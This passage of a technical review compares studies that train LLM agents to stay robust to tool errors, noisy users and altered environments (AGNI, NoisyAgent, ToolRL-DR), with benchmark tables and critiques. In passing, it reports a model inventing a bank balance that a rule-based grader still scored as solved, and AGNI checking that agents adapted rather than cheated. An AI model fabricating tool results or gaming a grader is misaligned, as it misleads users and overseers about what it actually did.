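Wu and colleagues generated the perturbations without reference to the variations in the test set, but replacement tools and fatal errors occur in both training and testing, so these two results show transfer within the same type of perturbation. The test in which a tool keeps its old name but has a new function is a harder case. Training included rewritten names but no tools of this kind, yet training on rewritten tools alone still reduced the loss from 50.4% to 14.9%. An agent can handle both rewritten names and changed functions by reading the tool's description instead of relying on its name.

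The refusal column shows that the effect of training can be narrow. An agent trained on recoverable tool errors refused only 1.7% of tasks with an unrecoverable one. Training it to try again after an error did almost nothing to teach it to stop when the error was unrecoverable.

The reasoning column probably shows transfer to the medical domain, although Wu and colleagues describe it as the test with reversed dependencies. Its losses without the remedy match those for the medical domain in their detailed results, both for the untrained model and at all four stages of fine-tuning. In those results, reversed dependencies reduce the fine-tuned agent's accuracy by 51.8% after 800 steps, compared with 28.0% in the column. It is therefore uncertain whether the remedy helps with reversed dependencies at all. The loss of 45.3% when an error names a replacement is also larger than in the detailed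 results, where it ranges from 21% to 41% depending on the tool.

After only 200 training steps, the agent trained on perturbed examples scored 23% to 29% above its clean accuracy in the first three tests. An unusually low baseline probably explains much of this. The agent trained on clean examples also scored 29% above its clean accuracy at that stage when irrelevant text surrounded the request.

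Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean tasks after perturbed training, so it is unknown whether the training makes the agent worse at them. Raising the perturbed share from 30% to 40% made all four results slightly worse, and Wu and colleagues suggest that too many perturbed examples dilute the clean ones. The 99.6% refusal rate might mean that the agent gives up on tasks it could solve, although it still completes most tasks when the error names a replacement.

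### When a familiar strategy stops working

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives each perturbation from what an agent relied on when it succeeded, rather than from a fixed list, which contains only the changes its designers thought of. The paper studies terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line. Such an agent may assume that it can write to a folder or that a program behaves in the usual way.

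The AGNI system uses GPT-5.5 throughout. The model attempts each task eight times, and AGNI extracts the assumptions behind the successful attempts. It then changes the environment so that one assumption no longer holds, while the instruction and the grading stay the same. The change may affect what the agent sees, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution fails, an adapted solution works and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight new attempts. It also checks that the successful attempts adapted to the change and did not cheat.

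In one task, the agent had to count how many lines in a set of log files contained the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero without an error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini flagged the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also flagged them, but it repeated its searches and reported that the words were absent.

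Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of original and altered tasks from three sources. Altering the tasks lowered the models' average success rate by 30.7 points on Endless Terminals (to 53.4%), by 26.0 points on TB-Lite (to 37.6%) and by 16.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2 (to 39.8%). Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell only from 92.7% to 74.7%. AGNI selects changes that defeat the original solution, so these drops can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

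Most of the models' difficulty was in working out what had changed. When the instruction described the change without advising how to handle it, the models regained an average of 71.7% of their lost success. Recognising a problem did not always lead to solving it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the problem in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 found a new strategy that worked in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

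### Training on changes drawn from the agent's strategy

The team then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three sets of 8,000 tasks. The first set contained only clean tasks, the second contained 4,000 clean tasks and altered versions of 4,000 different tasks, and the third contained both clean and altered versions of the same 4,000 tasks. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

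| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Clean tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Clean tasks and altered versions of others | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| The same tasks in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 |

Training on clean tasks mostly improved performance under familiar conditions. Replacing half of those tasks with altered ones, while keeping the total the same, more than doubled success on altered tasks and barely reduced it on the original ones. Wu and colleagues' study lacks this comparison on clean tasks. On TB-Lite, which supplied no training tasks, success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0% with paired training, which is encouraging but still very low.

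Singh and colleagues also had the agent label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Paired training with these labels raised success to 37.9% on altered tasks and 64.3% on original ones. When they gave the agent extra reward for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the share of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2% and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

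Singh and colleagues argue that predefined perturbations suit terminal work poorly, because whether a change matters depends on how the agent approaches the task. For example, renaming a program doesn't affect an agent that never uses it. The narrow gains from Wu and colleagues' separate perturbations also suggest that a short list leaves gaps. But Singh and colleagues did not train an agent on a fixed list for comparison, so it is untested whether their method closes those gaps any better. The same system also generated the training and test changes from the same four categories, so the gains show transfer to new tasks but not to a new kind of failure. AGNI is also limited because it discards every change that GPT-5.5 cannot overcome in eight attempts.

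## NoisyAgent, reinforcement learning with gradually increasing noise

Singh and colleagues kept altered tasks at half of the training set throughout training. NoisyAgent, a reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, starts with only clean tasks and adds more frequent and severe disturbances as the agent learns to cope with them. Its agents did better than conventionally trained ones on both noisy and clean tasks, but most of the gain seems to come from the noise itself and little from its gradual increase.

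### Seven kinds of noise

In NoisyAgent, noise means an imperfection in what the agent reads from the user or a tool. The table illustrates the seven kinds with the flight from Lisbon to Oslo.

| Source | Noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | The user wants to fly "at the end of the week" and names no day |
| User | Inconsistent | The user asks for Friday, then mentions having to arrive on Thursday |
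| User | Redundant | The user describes their last holiday before making the request |
| Tool | Failure | The search returns an error |
| Tool | Incomplete | The list of flights breaks off after the second entry |
| Tool | Misleading | The list gives a wrong price for one flight |
| Tool | Redundant | The list arrives with pages of server logs |

An appendix adds an eighth kind, out-of-scope requests by the user, which is missing from the main description.

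The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct plays the user and generates the noise. It changes the simulated user's behaviour before the task starts and alters randomly selected tool results while the agent works. Another model, which the team trained for the purpose, grades each attempt against a list of criteria.

Tasks with user noise stay solvable because the user's underlying goal is fixed, so the agent can resolve a contradiction by asking. The safeguard for tool noise is weaker. The noise affects only some results, so the agent can often call the tool again or check with another one, but Chen and colleagues describe no test of whether the correct information is still available. This matters most for misleading results, such as a wrong price, because they look correct and the agent has no reason to check them.

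### Separate averages for clean and noisy attempts

For each training task, the agent makes a group of independent attempts, some in a clean environment and some with noise. The group has 64 attempts according to the main text and 32 according to the appendix. NoisyAgent compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions:

Â_clean = (r − μ_clean) / σ_clean

Â_noise = (r − μ_noise) / σ_noise

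This is the GRPO advantage, except that the clean attempts and the noisy ones each have their own mean and standard deviation. NoisyAgent then uses both sets in the same update.

Suppose the agent tries the Lisbon booking eight times, four of them with noise. Three clean attempts succeed, but only one noisy attempt does. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are as follows.

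| Attempt | One shared average | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With a shared average, the successful noisy attempt gets no more credit than a clean success. The four noisy attempts together receive −2 and the four clean ones +2 because the noisy tasks were harder. Using separate averages for noisy and clean attempts brings both totals to zero and gives the rare noisy success the most credit.

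Chen and colleagues do not specify whether their grader gives partial credit. If it does, a shared average can penalise even the best noisy attempt. Suppose the clean attempts score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the noisy ones 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The best noisy attempt falls just below the shared mean of 0.55, so its advantage is −0.13 and training makes its steps less likely. Measured against only the noisy attempts, whose mean is 0.2, its advantage is +1.73.

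Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Stratified GRPO*. Before division by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage under a shared average equals its advantage within its own group, plus the group's average minus the shared average. In the first example, that difference is 0.25 − 0.5, so every noisy attempt loses 0.25 whatever the agent did. Zhu and colleagues studied agents that use a search engine and grouped their attempts by features such as the number of searches. Their method, which mixes separate averages with some of the shared one, beat ordinary GRPO by up to 11.3 points.

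Their case differs from NoisyAgent's because a search agent chooses how often to search, whereas NoisyAgent's training program assigns noise to attempts. The loss of 0.25 therefore applies equally to everything the agent might do under noise. Over very many attempts it would largely cancel out, because training cannot make every possible response less likely at once. With a few dozen attempts per task it cancels only roughly, which makes the updates more erratic. Separate averages should therefore help NoisyAgent mainly by making training steadier. The size of that benefit is unknown because Chen and colleagues did not train a version with one shared average for noisy and clean attempts.

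### When the noise increases

NoisyAgent decides when to add noise by measuring a robustness gap:

Δ = success rate on clean attempts − success rate on noisy attempts

Both rates come from the same tasks. When the gap between them for one type of noise falls below five percentage points, the method treats the agent as adapted to the current level. It then increases the share of attempts with that noise and makes the noise harder, by altering tool results more often or making the user's behaviour more extreme. The share starts at zero and never exceeds half of all attempts.

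For example, an agent that succeeds in 40% of clean attempts and 37% of noisy ones has a gap of 0.03, so the noise increases. If its noisy success rate then drops to 30%, the gap is 0.10 and the noise stays at that level until the agent catches up. Chen and colleagues do not give the step size or define the difficulty levels.

The gap is an imperfect measure of robustness because it is also small when an agent fails at almost everything. On the online travel tasks used for testing, untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise and 0.75% with it. It lost more than half of its successes, but the gap was only one percentage point, so the rule would treat it as adapted. Under the test noise, the untrained model's gap was below the threshold in four of the six domains. On difficult tasks, the schedule could therefore raise the noise before the agent has learned to handle it. Measuring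 the share of successes lost would avoid this.

### AgentNoiseBench

Chen and colleagues tested their agents on two parts of *AgentNoiseBench*, which adds noise to existing benchmarks. One part is based on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The other is based on VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and online travel.

The benchmark's noise categories come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. A language model generated the noise, and its instructions were refined to harm the performance of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Every agent faced noise from the same final instructions. Because the noise was chosen for its effect, the test is harsher than a sample of everyday faults.

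Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Faulty tools reduced accuracy more than unclear users did. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 81% on clean τ²-Bench tasks, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. The developers suggest that a model can often infer what a vague user meant, but cannot infer a fact that a tool failed to return. Tool failures were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and contradictions were the most harmful kind of user noise. Reasoning models were not reliably more robust. They often treated the noise as an important clue and built an elaborate explanation around it.

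Some of the detailed results look unreliable. In the airline tasks, all 16 models have exactly the same score with and without one kind of user noise, which is implausible because agents' results vary between runs. Scores in the in-store tasks are also identical with and without redundant tool output. The clean success rate of o3 on food delivery is 39.0% in one set of results and 53.7% in another. Small differences on this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

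### Results with and without noise

The team trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, for 100 training steps each and compared NoisyAgent with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, all of which used only clean tasks. DAPO, as configured here, lets one update raise the probability of a step more than it can lower it. GSPO limits how much an update can change the probability of a whole attempt, whereas GRPO applies the limit to each token. GSPO is the fairest comparison because NoisyAgent is built on it. The table shows success rates under noise in per cent, averaged over four runs.

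| Model | Domain | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 24.12 | 30.48 | 29.39 | 31.80 | 36.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 23.00 | 33.50 | 31.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Telecom | 21.05 | 31.58 | 34.21 | 34.43 | 38.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Delivery | 11.75 | 15.25 | 15.75 | 16.00 | 21.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | In-store | 8.50 | 14.25 | 12.75 | 15.00 | 16.25 |
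| Qwen3-8B | Travel | 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 31.14 | 38.16 | 36.18 | 37.72 | 43.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 31.50 | 37.00 | 39.50 | 39.00 | 46.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Telecom | 26.54 | 36.84 | 38.16 | 39.25 | 43.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | Delivery | 19.50 | 23.25 | 24.00 | 23.75 | 28.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | In-store | 14.75 | 19.50 | 16.75 | 17.50 | 22.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Travel | 5.50 | 7.25 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 9.50 |

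NoisyAgent had the highest score in every row. Its average lead over GSPO was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. Training on clean tasks also helped a good deal under noise. On noisy retail tasks, GSPO raised the smaller model's success rate by 7.7 points, and NoisyAgent added another 4.6 points.

NoisyAgent was also ahead on all the clean versions of these tasks, by smaller margins. It beat GSPO by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen3-8B and 1.8 with Qwen3-32B. On clean retail tasks, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 47.59% with NoisyAgent and 46.49% with GSPO. Training with noise did not visibly reduce performance on clean tasks, even though noisy attempts replaced up to half of the clean ones used in GSPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise works like added difficulty and teaches the agent to recover from errors and resolve ambiguities.

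Whether noise improves clean performance is less certain. Judging by the scores, each VitaBench domain has 100 tasks, so the half-point gain on clean travel tasks with Qwen3-8B is two more successes in 400 attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluations but report no repeated training runs or margins of error. NoisyAgent scores higher in all 12 clean comparisons, but these come from only two trained models and are not independent.

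In the retail results for the smaller model, noise lowered the scores of the untrained model and NoisyAgent by the same 11.19 points. Because NoisyAgent started from a higher clean score, its relative loss was 23.5%, compared with 31.7% for the untrained model. GSPO, which trained on clean tasks, lost 31.6%. Clean training therefore made the agent more capable but left the share of its successes lost to noise almost unchanged, while training with noise reduced that share.

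On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per task after NoisyAgent training, compared with 13.7 after GSPO, but wrote almost twice as much text outside its reasoning. This text also grew on clean tasks, from an average of 1,982 tokens to 3,923. The only measured drawback on clean tasks was that the agent generated about 24% more text in total, including its reasoning, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

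In one noisy retail task, a user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. Both NoisyAgent and the untrained model found the orders and got the user's confirmation. NoisyAgent then processed both returns at once, while the untrained model recommended desk lamps and discussed student discounts but never processed the return. Of the 23 tasks Chen and colleagues found in this domain where NoisyAgent succeeded and the untrained model failed, the untrained model had gathered everything it needed but did not take the decisive action in 78%. They conclude that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding to action. The comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have fixed many of the same failures.

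### How much the gradual increase contributes

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. They did this only for Qwen3-8B on food delivery and got these success rates, in per cent.

| Training | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
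| Full NoisyAgent | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise of fixed difficulty raised success on noisy tasks to 20.00%, from 16.00% with clean training. Gradually increasing the noise raised it by another 1.5 points, or six successes in 400 attempts, which is small enough to be due to chance. Fixed noise therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total gain.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of increasing the noise gradually, because Chen and colleagues do not report how severe the fixed noise was. If it was milder than the noise at the end of the schedule, the full method may have done better because its agent practised on harder cases, not because the noise increased gradually. A fairer test would train two agents on the same perturbations, one in order of increasing severity and the other in random order.

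Putting noise in every attempt had a much larger effect. The resulting agent did worse under noise than one trained only on clean attempts, and on clean tasks it did hardly better than the untrained model. Keeping some attempts clean is clearly important, but any of three changes could account for the drop: the amount of noise at least doubles, the agent never practises the task undisturbed, and no clean attempts remain for calculating a separate average or a robustness gap.

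A likely cause is that too few attempts succeed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which every tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. A three-billion-parameter model learned about equally well with failure rates of up to 5%. At 10%, its final success rate dropped significantly, which the researchers attribute to the agent completing too few tasks to get reliable reward signals. This supports limiting the noise, at least for a small model, but doesn't show that gradually increasing noise is better than constant mild noise.

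Meituan, the Chinese company where several of NoisyAgent's authors work, had already used a similar schedule on a far larger model. In January 2026, the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compared training with and without noise on a model with 560 billion parameters. Training with noise raised success from 13.3% to 20.5% on a noisy version of VitaBench and from 62.2% to 67.1% on a noisy version of τ²-Bench. Scores on the clean versions rose by about one point. This is good evidence that noise also helps large models. However, the team did not train a version with constant noise, so the only evidence that the schedule itself helps is the six extra successes in food delivery.

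### Which kinds of transfer the results show

NoisyAgent trains agents on largely the same categories of noise that *AgentNoiseBench* uses to test them, and eight of the 12 people who developed NoisyAgent also worked on the benchmark. Both include ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant requests. The benchmark has five kinds of tool noise because it separates false facts from misleading hints, but NoisyAgent's definition of misleading results covers both.

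The benchmark has two other kinds of user noise, topic drift and boundary probing. In its example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. With topic drift, the passenger also wants to know about meals and aisle seats, while with boundary probing, the passenger asks whether one suitcase over the limit would be acceptable. Boundary probing resembles the out-of-scope requests in NoisyAgent's appendix, so topic drift is the only category that may be new to the agent. Chen and colleagues report results by domain and not by type of noise, so we can't tell how the agent handled topic drift. It would also be a modest test, since ignoring irrelevant details already helps with redundant requests.

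The noisy results are therefore evidence of same-type transfer at most, and only if the test tasks were new. According to the main text, the agents trained on purpose-built synthetic tasks, but according to the appendix, they trained on tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, in the same six domains as the test. The appendix mentions no split between training and test tasks. If the tasks overlapped, the lead over GSPO would still be meaningful, because the GSPO agent practised on the same tasks, but it would show better handling of noise only on familiar tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a later training method that also uses this benchmark, states its precautions more clearly. It separates whole families of environments, because tasks within a family share a database and tools, and it checks the generated training instructions for near-duplicates of benchmark instructions.

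In the tests, GPT-4.1 played the user instead of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the instructions for generating noise had been refined to cause as much damage as possible. The agent's gains therefore held with a different simulated user and probably with differently worded noise. But they are no evidence that the agent can handle types of noise it wasn't trained on. Testing that would require leaving a category such as tool failures out of training and testing the agent on it separately, as Zhou and colleagues did with runtime errors.

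## ToolRL-DR, a test on a kind of failure never seen in training

Zhou and colleagues tested their perturbation-trained model on timeouts and other runtime errors, which they had kept out of training. The model recovered from these errors more often than one trained on clean examples, which is evidence that the training transfers to other types of failure. However, the untrained model also recovered more often than the clean-trained one, so about half of the gain only undid harm from clean training.

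### AgentRobustBench

The test uses AgentRobustBench, which Zhou and colleagues called RobustBench-TC in the first version of their work, *When Simulation Lies*. It contains 199 clean tasks from five older benchmarks. In each task, the agent reads a request and a list of tools and must write the correct call. Applying 22 types of perturbation to these tasks gives another 3,522 cases, in four groups.

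| Group | Types | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The wording of the request or of the tool descriptions | A request about a gene mutation contains "teh" and "mutaiton" |
| Action | 6 | The tools on offer | The list contains two tools called AddAgenda, and only one is right |
| Reward | 6 | Tool names and information about cost or speed | The user wants a cost-effective option, and the agent has to compare AddAgenda with AddAgenda_1 |
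| Transition | 6 | The result of the first call | The agent looks up the capital of Brazil and reads that the tool timed out |

The transition group covers runtime errors: timeouts, rate limits, rejected credentials, server errors, unreadable responses and responses in an unexpected format. To keep the benchmark realistic, Zhou and colleagues matched each type of perturbation to a reported software fault or a published study, though the match is loose for four types. The duplicate tool names, for instance, come from a report that OpenAI's toolkit for agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

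The benchmark scores each answer by fixed rules that compare the agent's call with a reference call. This makes the scores reproducible, but an agent can make the correct call without completing the task. In one clean task, a model wrote the correct call to look up a bank balance but, in the same message, reported a balance of $1,000 that no tool had returned, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

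The rules always count another correct call as the right response to a runtime error. That makes sense after a timeout, but after rejected credentials the same call would normally fail again, and it may be wiser to stop, as PALADIN recommends when a permission is missing. OpenAI's o4-mini made the correct call in 62.3% of tasks with a timeout, but in only 9.5% of those with rejected credentials and 7.0% of those with a rate limit. Some of the responses counted as failures may have been sensible.

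### Uneven drops across 21 models

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of 21 models fell from clean tasks to perturbed ones. The average drop was about 3 percentage points for observation perturbations, 15 for action, 41 for reward and 29 for runtime errors. Models generally coped with typing errors and paraphrases, but often chose the wrong tool when its name was misleading, or gave up when a call failed.

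The figure for reward is probably too high. In two of the six reward types, the right tool has an abbreviated name, such as cou_info.cap, and appears alongside a tool with the full name, country_info.capital. The printed examples of these types contain no request for a cheap or fast tool, so it is unclear why an agent should prefer the abbreviated one. No model scored above 22% on either type, and the two types together make up about 41% of the reward cases. The action and reward groups also leave out tasks from one of the five source benchmarks, although the clean score includes them, so the drops for these groups are measured between partly different sets of tasks.

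Larger models were not reliably more robust. The table compares three families of models, with all figures in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reward drop | Runtime drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
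| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 39.7 | 21.8 |

A weak model can look robust when robustness is measured by the drop in points, because it has less accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the smallest runtime drop, 17.4 points, but it solved only 34.3% of tasks with a runtime error. Accuracy on these tasks also did not always increase with model size. LoopTool-32B solved 38.3% of them, while its 8B version solved 41.8%. The open models in the test have at most 32 billion parameters, so this finding may not hold for much larger ones.

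### The same recipe with different examples

ToolRL-DR applies domain randomization, the robotics method of varying the training environment, to a published method for training models to use tools. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on 4,000 examples, with four attempts at each, and split longer tasks into single steps. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the next tool call. A program then compares that call with the correct one without running it.

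The reward has two parts. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 point, and the content of the call earns between −3 and 3:

R_correct = 6 · (R_max / S_max) − 3

R_max is the number of points the call earns for matching the tool name, the parameter names and their values, and S_max is the highest number it could earn. Suppose the right call searches for flights with an origin, a destination and a date. The tool name is worth one point, the parameter names together are worth one, and each of the three values is worth one, so S_max is 5. A call with only the date wrong earns 4 points, which makes R_correct 1.8. R_correct ranges from −3 for a completely wrong call to 3 for a perfect one. Partial credit also makes attempts at the same task more likely to earn different rewards, which GRPO requires.

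Zhou and colleagues kept this reward and trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on different examples. For ToolRL-DR-Full, they replaced every clean example with one altered in one of 16 ways, covering all the observation, action and reward types. For ToolRL-DR-Mixed, they used 2,006 clean examples and 1,994 altered ones. They could not add runtime errors this way, because the model's calls never run during training, and they expected no improvement on these errors.

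The baseline is the 3B model that Qian's team released. A quarter of its training examples come from Hammer, a data set with randomized tool and parameter names, so even the "clean" training included one kind of perturbation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Untrained | Clean-trained | ToolRL-DR-Mixed | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
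| Observation | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Action | 41.3 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Reward | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |

The runtime drop was 31.5 points for the clean-trained model and 23.1 points for ToolRL-DR-Full, which is about 27% smaller. The test ran each of the 199 tasks once with each of the six errors, for a total of 1,194 cases. The clean-trained model failed 808 of these cases and ToolRL-DR-Full failed 702.

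In ToolRL-DR, perturbed training did not visibly reduce performance on clean tasks, even when every example was altered. In NoisyAgent, adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training. The results may differ because ToolRL-DR's altered examples still require only one correct call and give partial credit, so the model gets a useful signal from most of them.

The result for action perturbations is harder to explain. They made up six of the 16 types in training, yet ToolRL-DR-Full handled them no better than the clean-trained model did, even though it improved on a kind of failure left out of training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may be too limited to tell tools with the same name apart.

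### What the untrained model already did

The comparison with clean training doesn't show how much of the gain is an improvement over the untrained model. The untrained model's runtime drop was 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR-Full's 23.1. But the untrained model also had lower clean accuracy, so the number of failures is more informative. It failed 751 of the 1,194 cases, compared with 808 after clean training and 702 after fully perturbed training.

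ToolRL-DR-Full thus had 106 fewer failures than the clean-trained model, a gain of 8.9 points in accuracy, but only 49 fewer than the untrained model, a gain of 4.1 points. So 57 of the 106, or 54%, only bring it back to the untrained model's level. Zhou and colleagues report statistical tests only against the clean-trained model, and the 1,194 cases reuse the same 199 tasks, so the 4.1-point lead could be partly due to chance.

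The balance differs greatly between errors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each one.

| Error on the first call | Untrained | Clean-trained | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Unexpected format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

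Clean training did most of its harm on rate limits and rejected credentials, the two errors for which an immediate retry makes the least sense, and perturbed training did little more than undo that harm. On the other four errors, where retrying is reasonable, average accuracy was 46.0% for the untrained model, 44.1% for the clean-trained one and 51.6% for ToolRL-DR-Full. On these errors, clean training did little damage, and perturbed training seems to have improved on the untrained model.

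Clean training had a similar effect on the two other models that Qian's team released. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, clean accuracy rose from 57.3% to 70.4%, while accuracy under runtime errors fell from 36.8% to 32.5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, clean accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.8%, while accuracy under runtime errors fell from 34.3% to 33.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did far more damage. A version of the 3B model trained this way solved 59.8% of clean tasks but only 2.1% of those with a runtime error. This result fits Wu and colleagues' earlier suspicion that clean demonstrations teach a model to disregard feedback.

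The cause may be the single-step format rather than reinforcement learning itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) had two models write the next step in 191 partial attempts that contained a failed tool call. A model trained by reinforcement learning over several turns corrected 41.4% of the errors, and the base model corrected 27.2%. These were errors in the calls themselves, such as an unsupported argument, so the agent had to change the call rather than repeat it. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can improve recovery when the model can act on the outcome of its own calls.

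Another possible cause is the length of training. Zhou and colleagues say they kept ToolRL's settings, but they list three passes through the data in batches of 64, while Qian and colleagues list 15 passes in batches of 512. If the released model followed the published settings, it made five times as many passes through its data as ToolRL-DR did. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, longer reinforcement learning under fixed conditions made an agent less robust to some changes in its tools. So ToolRL-DR may have kept more of the untrained model's behaviour partly because it trained for less time. Training another model on clean examples for only three passes would test this.

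### The retry explanation

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to more persistent retrying. The clean-trained model often gave up. In one task, a user provided an access token and asked for a bank balance. The model wrote the correct call, but the call timed out. The model then asked for the token again instead of repeating the call.

To test the explanation, the team divided the failures into omitted calls, where the agent wrote only text, and wrong calls, where it used the wrong tool or arguments. The counts below are converted from the team's percentages.

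| After the error, the agent wrote | Clean-trained | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|
| The right call | 386 | 492 |
| A wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR-Full gave up in 140 fewer cases than the clean-trained model, and made 106 more right calls and 34 more wrong ones. It wrote a call in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the clean-trained model, and 52% of its calls were right, compared with 47%. If it had called more often with no change in accuracy, it would have gained about 66 successes. By this rough estimate, giving up less often accounts for about three fifths of the gain, and better calls account for the rest. The estimate assumes that the tasks on which the agent no longer gave up were about as difficult as the others.

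The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. The team did not divide the untrained model's failures in this way, so we don't know whether training on perturbed tasks made the model more persistent or training on clean tasks made it less persistent. It is also unclear why practice with misspelled requests and misleading prices would encourage retrying, since none of the training examples called for it. Perhaps the altered examples rewarded the model for writing a tool call even when the input looked wrong.

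A habit of retrying can also do harm. The benchmark scores a wrong call no lower than giving up, but an agent that responds to a timeout by booking the wrong flight has done worse than one that stops. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes smaller models that respond to an error by repeating the same invalid call. Its method trains the model on its own failed attempts, adding feedback on what went wrong and having the model try several ways to recover. On a multi-turn benchmark, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

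### How much perturbation is needed

Zhou and colleagues report that robustness to reward and observation perturbations rose with the amount of perturbation in training, from the clean-trained model to ToolRL-DR-Mixed, which received half the full amount, to ToolRL-DR-Full. Their figures support this only for reward perturbations, where the drop was 45.0 points after clean training, 36.4 for ToolRL-DR-Mixed and 33.1 for ToolRL-DR-Full. On observation perturbations, ToolRL-DR-Mixed had the largest drop, 4.9 points, compared with 2.0 after clean training and 0.9 for ToolRL-DR-Full.

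On runtime errors, the half dose worked as well as the full dose. The drop was 23.2 points with the half dose and 23.1 with the full dose, and ToolRL-DR-Mixed solved slightly more cases (509 compared with 492). On reward perturbations, it still achieved about 86% of the full dose's gain in accuracy. Half the examples therefore seem to provide most of the benefit, but each dose had only one training run, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

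### A second transfer test

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues withheld the reward perturbations instead. They trained one model on observation and action perturbations, and another on both of these plus reward perturbations. Both models trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the 696 reward cases.

| Training | Reward accuracy |
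|---|---|
| Clean examples | 18.8 |
| Observation and action perturbations | 23.0 |
| Observation, action and reward perturbations | 30.3 |

Training on other kinds of perturbation, without any reward perturbations, raised accuracy by 4.2 points over clean training (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Including reward perturbations added another 7.3 points. A little over a third of the total gain therefore came from transfer, and the rest came from direct practice.

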